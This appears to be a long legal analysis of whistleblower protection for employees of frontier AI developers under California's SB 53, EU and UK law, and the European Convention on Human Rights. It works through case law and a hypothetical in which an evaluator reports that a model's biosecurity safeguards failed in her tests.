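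The exclusion for policy disagreements should apply less strictly to SB 53, because the Legislature chose to protect reports of danger as well as violations. If every lawful decision to clear a model counted as policy, covered employees would have almost no protection when reporting dangers that the company had knowingly accepted. The exclusion would still apply to an employee who only tells managers that the company should be more cautious. An employee has a stronger claim to protection if they report that the model gave expert-level help with a pathogen in 10 of 50 attempts, and that anyone can repeat those attempts.

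### How likely must the harm be?

SB 53 requires a "specific and substantial danger". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same two adjectives, and Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have interpreted the federal phrase for three decades. The most useful guidance comes from *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, which the Federal Circuit considered in 2008 and 2010.

Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told The Washington Post that her force had too few officers to patrol a busy road and protect parks, and the government dismissed her. Her employers knew about the shortage and had made budget decisions that she disagreed with. The court identified three factors for judging a danger:

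1. How likely is the harm? A danger that could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify.
2. When could it happen? Harm in the near future counts for more than harm in the distant future.
3. How bad would it be?

In 2008 the court also held that the federal employment board had used the wrong test for Chambers's warnings about safety. The board had asked whether the government's error was so clear that reasonable people could not debate it, which is a test for gross mismanagement. Reasonable disagreement about a danger therefore does not turn a warning about it into a mere policy dispute. Chambers got her job back in 2011.

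The factors are hard to apply to AI catastrophes because the likelihood may be low while the consequences are enormous. A company could call a 2% chance improbable, and an employee could reply that nobody would call a bridge safe if it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The employee's argument seems stronger when the estimate rests on observed failures. If the estimate rests on a long chain of guesses, a court could fairly call the danger speculative, even if many people might die.

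### Which rulings bind a court applying SB 53?

No published ruling appears to have interpreted SB 53's whistleblower section yet. The table shows how much weight a court is likely to give the decisions above.

| Decision | Law it interpreted | Weight in a case under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| *Kolla's* | California's general whistleblower statute | Binding on that statute in every court; very persuasive on SB 53's similar wording |
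| *Ross*, *Mize-Kurzman* | The same statute | Trial courts in California normally follow them on that statute; persuasive on SB 53 |
| *Lachance*, *Chambers* | Whistleblower Protection Act | Analogy; *Chambers* is the most useful on "specific and substantial danger" |
| *Day*, *Sylvester* | Sarbanes-Oxley | Analogy |
| *Sanders* | Nuclear whistleblower law | Analogy, though the Ninth Circuit also covers California |
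| *Pensyl*, *Eltzroth* | Nuclear whistleblower law, on refusing work | More distant analogy |

An employee may bring claims under both California statutes in the same lawsuit, so a judge might have to apply *Kolla's* to one claim and decide whether to extend it to the other. A federal judge would have to follow the California Supreme Court's interpretation of state law. The Labor Department's decisions have less authority. Even federal courts have owed them less deference since 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

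### A worked example: 2% or 0.05%?

Suppose a covered employee at a Californian developer tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. She estimates that releasing a new model creates a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The internal review puts the chance at 0.05% and clears the model. An attack of that size would far exceed SB 53's casualty threshold.

Her estimate is 40 times the review's and implies a 9.6% chance of at least one attack over five years, compared with about 0.25% on the review's figure. The expected toll is 20 deaths a year on her estimate and 0.5 a year on the review's.

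Such a large gap can come from a single disagreement, without either side being unreasonable. Suppose both sides expect one serious attempt a year to use the model for an attack, and agree that the attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding if the model provides a crucial missing step. They disagree only about how often a determined attacker would get that step from the model.

| | Evaluator | Review |
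|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the model provides the step | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 2% | 0.05% |

The evaluator's 20% comes from 50 attempts with a new prompting method, 10 of which produced the step. The review's 0.5% comes from 1,000 automated prompts, five of which did. Which figure is the better estimate depends on which test better resembles what an attacker would do. The review has much more data, but most of it may come from prompts that no skilled attacker would use. Chance alone can't easily explain the evaluator's result, even with only 50 attempts. Her method's true success rate is very likely above 10%, which would still put the yearly risk at 1% or more.

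A disinterested observer could think the review was probably right and still be worried. If the observer gave the review's estimate a 90% chance of being correct and the evaluator's a 10% chance, the combined risk would be about 0.245% a year, or roughly 1 in 400, which is nearly five times the review's figure. A court wouldn't decide the case with this calculation, but it shows why the evaluator doesn't have to prove that she is more likely than the reviewers to be right.

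Her belief is probably reasonable before she hears the review's response, because she can describe a specific failure, reproduce it and explain how it could lead to deaths soon after release. The company's best argument is that, even by her own estimate, there is a 98% chance that nothing happens in a given year.

### What if the facts change?

Suppose the reviewers answered her evidence by repeating her 50 attempts and asking biologists to check the 10 worrying answers. The biologists found that nine contained a mistake that would ruin the attack. That leaves one attempt in 50 that produced usable help, so her own method now gives a yearly risk of 0.2%. If she keeps telling managers that the risk is 2% and ignores the biologists, she starts to resemble Day. She could still reasonably say that the risk is four times the review's figure. She could also defend her original estimate if she had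 evidence that a competent attacker would notice and correct the mistakes.

If the reviewers ignored her evidence, their conclusion does little to make her belief unreasonable. The 1,000 automated prompts show how the model responds to those prompts, and nobody has explained why her method is less realistic. Like Amersham in Brown's dissent, the company has reassuring measurements of something other than the problem the employee found. But she needs to be able to show that she submitted her results. Eltzroth's concern about his forearms didn't help him with the majority because the record didn't show that he had raised it with his managers.

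The case is harder if the company instead tells her that the reviewers considered her test and rejected it for reasons they can't share. She has good reason to give the specialists' disagreement some weight, and the company may have real security reasons for withholding details of a biological test. But a bare assurance gives her nothing to compare with her own results. Under the *Lachance* test, a court would also consider what she could readily have found out, for instance by requesting a summary of the review where the company offers one, as OpenAI does. If she asked for the reasons and the company refused, her claim to a reasonable belief remains fairly strong. If she never asked, the company will argue that she chose not to find out.

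New test results can support either side. If she repeats her method on the released version two weeks after clearance and gets the step in 6 of 30 attempts, the earlier review can't have considered that result, and her belief is better supported. But suppose an outside laboratory has experts try her method 200 times against improved safeguards, and they never succeed. Even allowing for chance, the true success rate is then probably below 1.5%, which implies a yearly risk below 0.15%. A reasonable specialist would have to lower her estimate or explain what the laboratory got wrong.

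Finally, suppose she accepts the 0.05% estimate but thinks the risk is too high to take. Her belief about the facts is reasonable because the company shares it. The dispute is about whether a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 gives no minimum probability, so a court could decide either way. The company will probably cite *Mize-Kurzman* and call this a difference of opinion about policy. She would do better to explain why the danger is serious, for instance by comparing it with the risks regulators accept from other technologies, than to say she would have decided differently.

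### What would an adequate explanation contain?

None of these rulings lists what an AI company must tell an employee whose objection it has rejected. But the nuclear decisions and the example suggest that an explanation should do most of the following if the company wants to rely on it later:

- It should identify the employee's actual evidence. A reply about 1,000 automated prompts doesn't answer a concern about a different prompting method.
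- It should describe what the reviewers did to check that evidence, such as repeating the test or asking independent biologists to examine the answers. In *Blackburn*, describing the usual procedures wasn't enough.
- It should give the results in enough detail for someone with the employee's training to judge them. If the company must withhold dangerous details, it can let the employee read them in a secure setting or have a specialist whom both sides trust check them.
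- It should say where the two estimates diverge. The evaluator can respond usefully to "we think your method succeeds 2% of the time, not 20%", but not to "we consider the overall risk acceptable".
- It should cover the version of the model and the safeguards that the company will actually release, and say what new evidence would make it reopen the question.

The company doesn't have to convince the employee. Once it has replied carefully, it can reasonably expect her to address its points instead of repeating her objection. *Wilson* suggests that the company also doesn't owe a detailed answer to a vague complaint. If a researcher writes only that the model "feels unsafe", for example, the reviewers have nothing to test.

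Meeting this standard would take time, and a developer with hundreds of safety staff could not write a full technical reply to every worried message. It could reserve such replies for objections that include new evidence or identify a specific error in the review. If an employee objects to how much risk the developer has accepted, it should state what that risk is, who accepted it and why the benefits justify it. That would show that the decision was deliberate, but it wouldn't prove that an employee who considers the same level of risk dangerous is unreasonable.

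## When is it protected to go public, and to keep doing so?

If the evaluator in that example took her results to a newspaper, neither of California's whistleblower statutes would protect her, even if her belief was reasonable. Sarbanes-Oxley and section 740 of New York's Labor Law don't protect disclosures to the press either. The European Union and the United Kingdom protect some public disclosures, depending largely on what the employee tried first and what happened as a result.

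### Why US law rarely protects talking to the press

In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing dismissed two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper that the company's controls over its computer systems were weak. The auditors argued that a newspaper story can bring information to Congress or a regulator, both of which may receive reports under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the media weren't among the recipients Congress had chosen. The court didn't need to decide whether the auditors' concerns were reasonable.

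Government employees have a much stronger right. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency was cancelling overnight missions shortly after a warning about hijackings. He complained without success to a supervisor and an inspector general's office, then told a reporter. The agency later dismissed him, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect his disclosure. A government scientist who tests AI models could rely on that ruling if no statute made the results secret, but an employee of the developer who got the same results could not. The First Amendment wouldn't protect that employee from retaliation by the developer either, because it restricts the government and not private employers.

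One argument for leaving the press off the list is that an attorney general can read a dangerous test result without publishing it. This assumes that the official will act on the report, but California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to do so when the danger breaks no law.

### When does EU law allow it?

Under Article 15 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, employees who reveal a breach of EU law to the public have protection in any of three situations:

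1. They have already reported the breach to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline.
2. They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They reasonably believe that a report to an authority would lead to retaliation or has little prospect of success. The reason must lie in the particular circumstances, such as evidence that someone may destroy or an authority that is colluding with the company.

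The company's failure to act on an employee's complaint doesn't by itself protect her if she goes public. She must also have reported to an authority, unless there is an imminent danger or a specific reason not to.

Under the Directive's deadlines, an employee who reports to the company and an authority on the same day may have to wait half a year before going public is protected, and one who tries the company first could wait more than nine months. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of first suspecting that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

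A report to the EU's AI Office might not count toward protection for going public, because Article 15 refers to reports made under the Directive's chapters on company channels and national authorities. An employee who may later want to go public would be safer also sending the report to a national authority.

### Is a reasoned clearance "appropriate action"?

The Directive defines "follow-up" but not "appropriate action". Follow-up means checking whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, addressing the breach. Closing the case can count as follow-up, so neither the company nor the authority has to agree with the employee. But under the Directive's preamble, a breach remains unaddressed if nobody properly assessed or investigated it, and courts should judge this by objective criteria.

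Under Article 15, action must be "in response to the report", so a review that the company finished before receiving the report shouldn't count, as under Grassley's bill. Repeating the evaluator's test and explaining the result would count. A second clearance that addresses her evidence could therefore be appropriate action, even if it later proves wrong.

Under Article 15, an employee who goes public because of an imminent danger needs only reasonable grounds for believing in it. The article makes no such allowance for an employee who goes public because her earlier reports failed, so her protection depends on whether anyone actually took appropriate action. A court could decide years later that a brief letter from the authority was adequate, and she would then have had no protection, even if she had reasonably believed it was inadequate.

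The authority's response to a report probably matters more than the company's. If national officials examine the evaluator's results and explain why they found no breach, she would need new facts or a different legal ground to be protected if she then went to a newspaper.

Employees who can't wait will usually have to rely on the danger posed by the breach. The breach only has to be one that "may" endanger the public interest, so an unlikely catastrophe could qualify. Publishing a model's weights fits the idea of irreversible damage better than running the model on the company's own servers, because the company can't take back weights that anyone may have copied. It can switch off a model on its own servers, although that would come too late if someone had already used the model to make a pathogen.

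Evidence that managers are deleting the test logs might justify going public without first reporting to a regulator, but a general distrust of regulators does not. An employee who fears dismissal should be ready to explain why a confidential report to an authority would not have protected her.

### How UK law tests a disclosure to the press

The UK's main rule for disclosures outside the usual channels, section 43G of the Employment Rights Act 1996, isn't limited to disclosures to the press. Someone in the position of Mikita Balesni, who sent a proposal to an outside researcher, could try to rely on it if the proposal contained information about a danger. Article 15 of the EU Directive would help less, because sending a document privately to one person doesn't put it in the public domain.

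A tribunal applying section 43G works through four requirements:

1. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. The worker is not acting for personal gain, such as a payment for the story.
3. The worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing. Alternatively, the worker reasonably expects to suffer for telling them, or no prescribed person covers the subject and the employer is likely to hide or destroy the evidence.
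4. It is reasonable to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

An employee who objects after an internal review will usually have told the employer already. She can also tell a newspaper how the company responded, because the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* still treats this as substantially the same information she gave the employer. Parliament removed the Act's good faith requirement in 2013, so a company can no longer defeat her claim by showing that she was angry with her managers.

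Most disputes will therefore turn on whether going public was reasonable. The tribunal must consider:

- who received the disclosure
- how serious the problem is
- whether it is continuing or likely to happen in future
- whether the disclosure breaks a duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else
- what the employer or prescribed person did about the earlier report, or might reasonably be expected to have done
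- whether the worker followed any procedure the employer had authorised

The confidentiality factor covers duties the employer owes to others, such as a customer whose conversations appear in a log. A developer's interest in its own secrets isn't a listed factor, but the tribunal can still weigh it as part of all the circumstances.

Once a review has cleared the model, the tribunal is likely to give most weight to how the employer responded to the evaluator's earlier report. It can compare that response with what a careful developer would have done. If the reviewers repeated her test and explained why they disagreed, going to a newspaper looks less reasonable. If they replied only that the model had passed its review, she can argue that nobody dealt with her report. The list of prescribed persons also includes no regulator specifically for frontier AI, so a tribunal can't easily blame her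 for failing to consult one.

Section 43H, which covers "exceptionally serious" failures, is simpler. The worker still needs a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, must not be seeking personal gain and must act reasonably, but doesn't need to have told anyone first. A model that could help kill thousands of people is an obvious candidate. However, the failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and the worker's reasonable belief that it is may not be enough. The tribunal might then have to assess a disputed biology test for itself. An evaluator who has already complained internally may do just as well under section 43G.

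### What the European Court of Human Rights weighs

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the UK and all the EU countries have signed, protects freedom of expression. The Convention binds governments, so an employee can't use it to sue a developer directly. But the European Court of Human Rights can find that a country's courts gave a whistleblower too little protection, and British tribunals must interpret section 43G in line with the Convention where they can.

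The Court set out its approach in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of press at the Moldovan chief prosecutor's office, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a case against police officers. The office dismissed him. The Court ruled for him, partly because the chief prosecutor had known about the interference for months and showed no sign of acting on it.

Yurttaguel (2024) lists the six criteria that the Court developed in *Guja*. The European Court of Human Rights restated them in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), and weighs them together without ranking them:

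- whether the employee had another effective channel
- how much the public needed the information
- whether the information was authentic
- whether the employee acted in good faith
- how much damage the disclosure did, compared with its value to the public
- how severe the punishment was

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies, and a court fined him €1,000. EU Law Analysis' *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) explains that Luxembourg's Court of Appeal thought the damage to PwC outweighed the public's interest in the documents, and that a smaller panel of the European Court of Human Rights agreed. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest panel, reversed that result. Dirk Voorhoof, a media law scholar, calls the judgment "highly protective of whistle-blowers" in *European Court of Human Rights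 (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

PwC's tax work was lawful, so the judgment could help an employee who objects to a lawful clearance. The Court accepted that the public can have an interest in conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and even in matters where people disagree about whether there is any harm. These interests weigh less than the interest in exposing a crime. The Court also saw little point in expecting Halet to warn his superiors about work that was the firm's normal business. Releasing a model with a known risk may also be a developer's normal business, but the developer could reply that an internal warning was not pointless because its safety review exists to reconsider such decisions.

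The Court was less generous in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021). Lothar Gawlik, a deputy chief physician, found electronic records suggesting that his superior had ended several patients' lives with morphine. He told a member of parliament and then the prosecutors, and the hospital dismissed him. The electronic records were incomplete, and paper files that Gawlik could easily have consulted showed that the patients had received proper palliative care. The Court accepted that he had no improper motive, but ruled against him because he had made a very grave accusation without checking it properly.

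Gawlik went to officials rather than a newspaper, so employees who go public should expect courts to be at least as demanding of them. An AI evaluator should read whatever she can obtain of the review before telling a journalist that it missed something. If she has done that and still turns out to be wrong, *Halet* helps her. The Court held that someone who carefully checked information doesn't lose protection merely because it later proves inaccurate.

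### A surgeon who kept going public

Edwin Jesudason, a children's surgeon at Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool, began reporting concerns in 2009 about his colleagues' competence and about bullying and racism in the department. The National Health Service (NHS) trust that ran the hospital asked the Royal College of Surgeons to review the department. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's summary in *Mr E Jesudason v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2018), the College reported in August 2011 that care met the general UK standard. But in 5 of the 20 cases that witnesses had identified, the College found that either the care was below par or oversight appeared weak. It also thought the department was too defensive about criticism.

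Jesudason was unhappy with the review and resigned in December 2012 after dropping a High Court case against the trust. In 2013 and 2014 he took his criticisms to Channel 4, the BBC, the British Medical Association and a European association of paediatric societies. Both sides agreed that the law had protected nearly all his earlier disclosures, but the employment tribunal held that it did not protect these later ones. They contained little new information, the College had already reported on the allegations, and the trust was carrying out a plan based on the College's recommendations, so the problems were unlikely to continue.

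The Court of Appeal agreed in 2020, according to *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G* (2020), a summary by Old Square Chambers, whose barrister represented the trust. Most of the complaints were old, false or both. Some concerned his resignation, including an incorrect claim that someone had offered him a six-figure sum to keep quiet. The court held that one reasonable complaint could not make up for a collection of unjustified ones. It said whistleblowers "must take some responsibility for the way in which complaints or concerns are framed".

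Jesudason had also sent a letter to a parliamentary committee and copied it to the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. The letter was protected as a disclosure to the Commission, but the court rejected his argument that this protected it for every other recipient. Similarly, if an AI employee emails a regulator and copies in a journalist, protection for the disclosure to the regulator would not automatically cover the disclosure to the journalist.

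*Jesudason* doesn't establish that a review ends the right to go public, though employers may cite it for that. The College was an outside body, it upheld some of the criticisms, and the trust was making changes. An AI company's own advisory group is less independent. If the company clears the model without adding safeguards, the employee can argue that the danger continues for as long as people can use the model.

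Jesudason argued that the College had not investigated some of his concerns. The Appeal Tribunal replied that his lawyers had not raised this when arguing that his disclosures were reasonable, and that the point would not have helped him anyway. An employee in his position should be able to name the precise question a review failed to answer.

### What may the company say in reply?

An employer may also respond when a worker goes public. The trust told politicians and regulators that independent investigations had found Jesudason's allegations "completely without foundation". The employment tribunal thought this overstated the College's findings, and the Court of Appeal held that such remarks harmed him, whatever the trust's purpose. He still lost because the trust made the remarks to limit the damage from partly misleading publicity, not to punish him for protected disclosures.

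The Employment Appeal Tribunal reached a similar result in *Dr Christopher Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025). Day, a junior doctor, had raised concerns about staffing on a night shift and later settled a claim against the trust. The trust then published several statements about the dispute. One of them harmed him, but the original tribunal found that his disclosures had not caused the trust to make it. The appeal judge corrected the tribunal on another point, holding that the law can cover statements an employer makes after the job ends.

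A British developer can therefore defend its clearance in public, and probably forcefully. It takes a greater risk if it misdescribes the review, for instance by claiming that outside experts rejected a concern they never examined.

### What makes a repeated warning reasonable?

Courts judge each disclosure by the circumstances when the employee made it. The Directive requires that she had reasonable grounds "at the time of reporting", and the British judges assessed Jesudason's later disclosures separately from his earlier ones. If an employee publishes an unprotected article, her employer still may not punish her for what she had already told a regulator.

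A further disclosure is easier to defend if it adds new information, even about a subject that is already public. Halet's documents concerned tax practices that the press had already exposed, and Luxembourg's courts thought they added too little. The Grand Chamber disagreed because a public debate can continue for years and draw on further evidence. Jesudason, by contrast, mostly repeated allegations that a review had already examined. For an AI employee, useful new information might be a failed test on an updated model, or the company's refusal to look at logs it had not seen before.

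It also matters who conducted the review and what they had access to. An employee has good reason to stop or change her claim if an outside laboratory has repeated her test, but much less reason if a second internal committee has read the first committee's report.

She should report the result of the review fairly, including the parts that go against her. She might tell a journalist, "The company tested my method and disagrees with my estimate, for these reasons." If she says the company ignored her when it had answered in detail, a court may doubt the rest of her account. She should also leave out weaker complaints about her managers, since including them could make the whole disclosure look irresponsible.

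Going to a journalist who specialises in the subject and checks claims before publishing is easier to defend than posting on X. But a careful post with no confidential information may be safer than giving the same journalist an entire folder of test results.

### Two newspaper articles

Suppose the evaluator works in London and a colleague in Dublin has the same evidence, that the new prompting method succeeded in 10 of 50 attempts. They submitted this through the official channel, but the reviewers never tried the method and cleared the model for release in two weeks.

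Each tells a newspaper that the review did not test a method that defeats the safeguards about one time in five. They give no details of the method or the weapon. The Londoner has a good case under section 43G. She had already reported the danger to the company, its response did not address her concern, and the danger is grave and about to spread. The company's best reply is that she should have gone to an authority before a newspaper, though she can answer that none of the prescribed persons specialises in AI.

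Under the Directive, her colleague in Dublin must first identify a breach of EU law. She can argue that tests which ignore a known method fall below the state of the art that the AI Act requires. She has not waited for an authority to respond, so she must rely on an imminent danger, and a release in two weeks fits that requirement well. Irish law may also help her because it covers danger to health and safety even when no law has been breached.

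After the articles appear, the company strengthens the safeguards and hires an outside laboratory, which tries the method 200 times without success. The company sends both women the results. Four months later they tell the newspaper that the model still fails one time in five, and don't mention the laboratory. They now resemble Jesudason, because they are repeating an old allegation after an outside test and a repair. They also resemble Gawlik, because they had evidence against their claim and did not address it.

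Suppose instead that an update weakens the safeguards again. Both women get the step in 6 of 30 new attempts, and the company refuses to look at the results. They tell the newspaper about these attempts and about the laboratory's earlier findings. They have a much better claim to protection this time, because the second article tells the public something new and honestly describes the evidence against it.

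| Law | First article | Second article, ignoring the laboratory | Second article, with new results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None |
| EU Directive | Arguable, if there is a breach and an imminent danger | Probably none | Arguable, on the same conditions |
| UK section 43G | Probably protected | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| Article 10 of the Convention | Fairly strong, unless an authority would have been effective | Weak | Fairly strong |

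No court has decided a case like this, so these are estimates. In both versions, the Dublin evaluator could improve her position by reporting the problem to an authority on the day she first raises it with the company, because that report starts the authority's deadline.

An employee who accepts the company's risk estimate but thinks the risk is too high has less to add in a second article. Her first might tell the public that the company knowingly accepted a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, which is important information if the company had kept it quiet. Once people know the figure, repeating that it is too high gives them her opinion but no new facts, and British law protects disclosures of *information*. In the EU, she may not have a breach to report at all.

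### Can an employee warn the public without publishing the details?

The strongest argument against protecting public disclosures about AI is that the evidence can itself be dangerous. If the evaluator published her prompts, anyone with access to the model could try them the same day. Publishing the model's answers might help someone make a weapon without using the model. Stolen weights are worse, because people who copy them can remove the safeguards. Once attackers learn a method, the company can't undo the disclosure the way it could correct a false accusation.

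People rarely need the prompts, the pathogen or the answers to understand the danger. The evaluator can leave these out and still reveal that the safeguards failed in 10 of 50 attempts, that the review didn't test the method, and that the company knew. A journalist could ask an independent biologist to examine the evidence in a secure setting, and a regulator could receive all of it.

The law already gives employees reasons to limit what they disclose. The European Union's Directive excuses them for breaking confidentiality only if they reasonably think the information is necessary to reveal the breach they are reporting, and working prompts would hardly ever meet that test. The Directive also leaves the rules on classified information in place, and doesn't excuse someone who committed a crime to get the documents. In the UK, a disclosure isn't protected if making it is an offence. Employees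 who are unsure what to leave out can ask a lawyer, since the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects disclosures made while getting legal advice.

If a whistleblower leaves out the details, readers can't check the success rate, and the company can reply that it has examined the method and found it harmless. Even a vague warning reveals that a weakness exists, which may encourage attackers to look for it.

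The danger and usefulness of a public warning depend partly on its timing. Before release, outsiders can't use the model, so a general warning gives attackers little help, and the company can still add safeguards. After release, more people can test the model to verify the warning, but more can also misuse it. Employees who have to wait six months for an authority to respond may be unable to go public until a warning is more dangerous and less useful.

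## How is retaliation proved, and what can an employee win?

An employee who warns the right recipient, with reasonable grounds, still has to connect the warning to her employer's treatment of her. Few employers admit to retaliation, and an AI company is more likely to say that the employee mishandled confidential information, as OpenAI did after its dismissals in October 2026. US whistleblower laws make that explanation harder to rely on than ordinary employment law does, but an employee who was careless with documents can still lose.

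### The steps of a claim

Suppose the evaluator from the worked example tells her manager that her prompting method defeats the model's safeguards in 10 of 50 attempts. She also emails the test log to a friend at a university. Three weeks later the company dismisses her, citing the email. A lawsuit under SB 53 would go through five steps:

1. *Protected disclosure.* Her warning to the manager counts if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief. The email doesn't, because outside researchers aren't among SB 53's recipients.
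2. *Knowledge.* Someone who influenced the dismissal must have known about the warning. If she used the anonymous channel, she needs evidence that the company knew or suspected who she was.
3. *Harmful action.* Dismissal is plainly enough. Losing access to unreleased models might also be enough if she can't do her job without it, even if her pay stays the same.
4. *Causal link.* She must show that the warning was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal.
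5. *The company's answer.* The company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her over the email even if she had never warned anyone. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence.

The evaluator only has to show that her side of the case is more likely true than not. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the company to prove its defense by "clear and convincing evidence", which in California means highly probable. If jurors think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the email alone, the company would win under the usual civil standard but lose under SB 53.

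In a large company, it can be hard to prove that the people responsible for a dismissal knew about the employee's report, since a security team may investigate, a manager may recommend dismissal and an executive may sign the letter. Jurors in a case against the bank UBS asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person with the final decision or everyone who had contributed to it. She told them to consider whether anyone who knew about the employee's report had affected the decision because of it. On that approach, the company could still be liable if the executive didn't know about the report but the manager recommended dismissal because of it.

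### What counts as a contributing factor?

Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG Architectural Finishes in Southern California. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the shop would have to discount it and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to an anonymous hotline and told the supervisor he refused to take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice, but the supervisor continued to evaluate Lawson, who was also missing sales targets. PPG dismissed him in 2017 for poor performance.

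A federal trial court ruled against Lawson because he hadn't shown that PPG's explanation was a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022) wrote for the California Supreme Court that this was the wrong test for the state's general whistleblower statute. An employer can have both a genuine and a retaliatory reason for a dismissal, so the employee has to prove only that retaliation contributed to it. The employer must then prove its same-decision defence, which is that it would have dismissed her anyway. According to Katz Banks Kumin's *California Supreme Court Ruling Affords Whistleblowers Greater Protection from Retaliation*, Lawson's case then went back to the trial court, which had to apply the correct standard.

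SB 53 assigns the burden of proof in almost the same words as the general statute, and LawAI describes SB 53's whistleblower rules as an extension of that statute, so courts will probably follow *Lawson*. The evaluator could admit that she broke the rules by sending the email and still win if her warning also contributed to her dismissal and the company can't prove that it would have dismissed her for the email alone.

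The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar test. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports on mortgage-backed securities. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint, although he had recently received a strong performance review. The bank blamed a large round of job cuts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected UBS's argument that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", according to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

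Kruger wrote that California's general statute requires retaliatory intent, so the California and US Supreme Courts seem to disagree. The difference may be small, because the US Supreme Court used "retaliatory intent" to mean something like hostility. A manager can like an employee and still dismiss her because her warnings are making customers nervous. That dismissal would satisfy the federal test, and it should also satisfy California's, since the warnings were a reason for it.

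Murray then lost on a different point. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of three judges held that the trial judge should not have told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. The disclosure must actually help cause the dismissal. For example, if a whistleblower's disclosure leads a company to consult lawyers before dismissing her, it has affected how the dismissal happened but may not have helped cause it.

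According to Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. On 24 November 2025, the Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). An employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim in New York therefore faces a stricter test than one in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit has used the broader wording. Kruger also quoted that wording with approval, which should help employees who sue under SB 53.

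The EU Directive is more favourable to employees at this stage. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. British law is less favourable in dismissal cases because the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal. A British AI company could win if it genuinely dismissed an employee mainly for leaking files, even if her warning played some part.

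### When the company blames a leak

According to the Supreme Court's summary in *Murray*, the same-decision defence requires the company to show that it would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if that employee had made no protected disclosure. A policy that permits dismissal for sending a log to an outsider therefore helps but is not enough. The company also needs evidence that it actually dismisses people for this.

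If the evaluator's only disclosure was the email to her friend, the developer has a simpler argument. It can admit that it dismissed her for sending the email, because SB 53 doesn't protect that disclosure. An employee who warned both a manager and an outsider must show that the warning to the manager was also a factor in the dismissal.

A protected report can also lead the employer to discover real misconduct. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a railway worker reported an injury, and the investigation found that he had taken railway ties from the company. A jury sided with him, but the Seventh Circuit reversed the verdict because the injury report, though it started the chain of events, was not a legal cause of his dismissal for theft. An AI company could make the same argument if it checked the evaluator's test results and found that she had copied a folder of unrelated secrets. The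 argument would be weaker if it had searched her files only because she complained.

### Taking documents as evidence

Employees often copy documents because they fear the company will delete them or deny that they exist. Courts don't always treat this as misconduct, but they don't treat whistleblowing as general permission to do it either. Three decisions show which factors courts consider.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud on the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of data before she left. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company on its claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court accepted that public policy might sometimes excuse such a breach, but said that she would have had to explain why she needed the documents, and that she had taken far too many to do that.

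In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the Sixth Circuit ruled against an employee who had given her lawyers confidential policyholder files during a lawsuit over unequal pay. The court considered how she got the files, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. She had come across the files innocently and shared them only with her lawyers, but they weren't evidence of unequal pay.

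The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board was more sympathetic in *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011). While reporting suspected tax violations, Matthew Vannoy had sent company files, including the Social Security numbers of about 1,600 people, to his personal email account. A judge had dismissed his complaint without a hearing. The Board sent the case back for the judge to determine whether Vannoy had taken the files to support his report.

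These decisions suggest that the evaluator should copy only the log of her 50 attempts. It would be safer still to copy nothing, write down where the log is stored and have a lawyer demand that the company preserve it. Once she sues, the company normally has to hand over relevant documents, and a court can penalise the company if it deleted the log after receiving the demand.

All three employees were pursuing suspected violations of law. Courts might not give the same leeway to an employee who reports a lawful danger. SB 53 doesn't mention copying files at home before making a protected report.

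### What the trade-secret immunity covers

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, shields people from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It applies in three situations:

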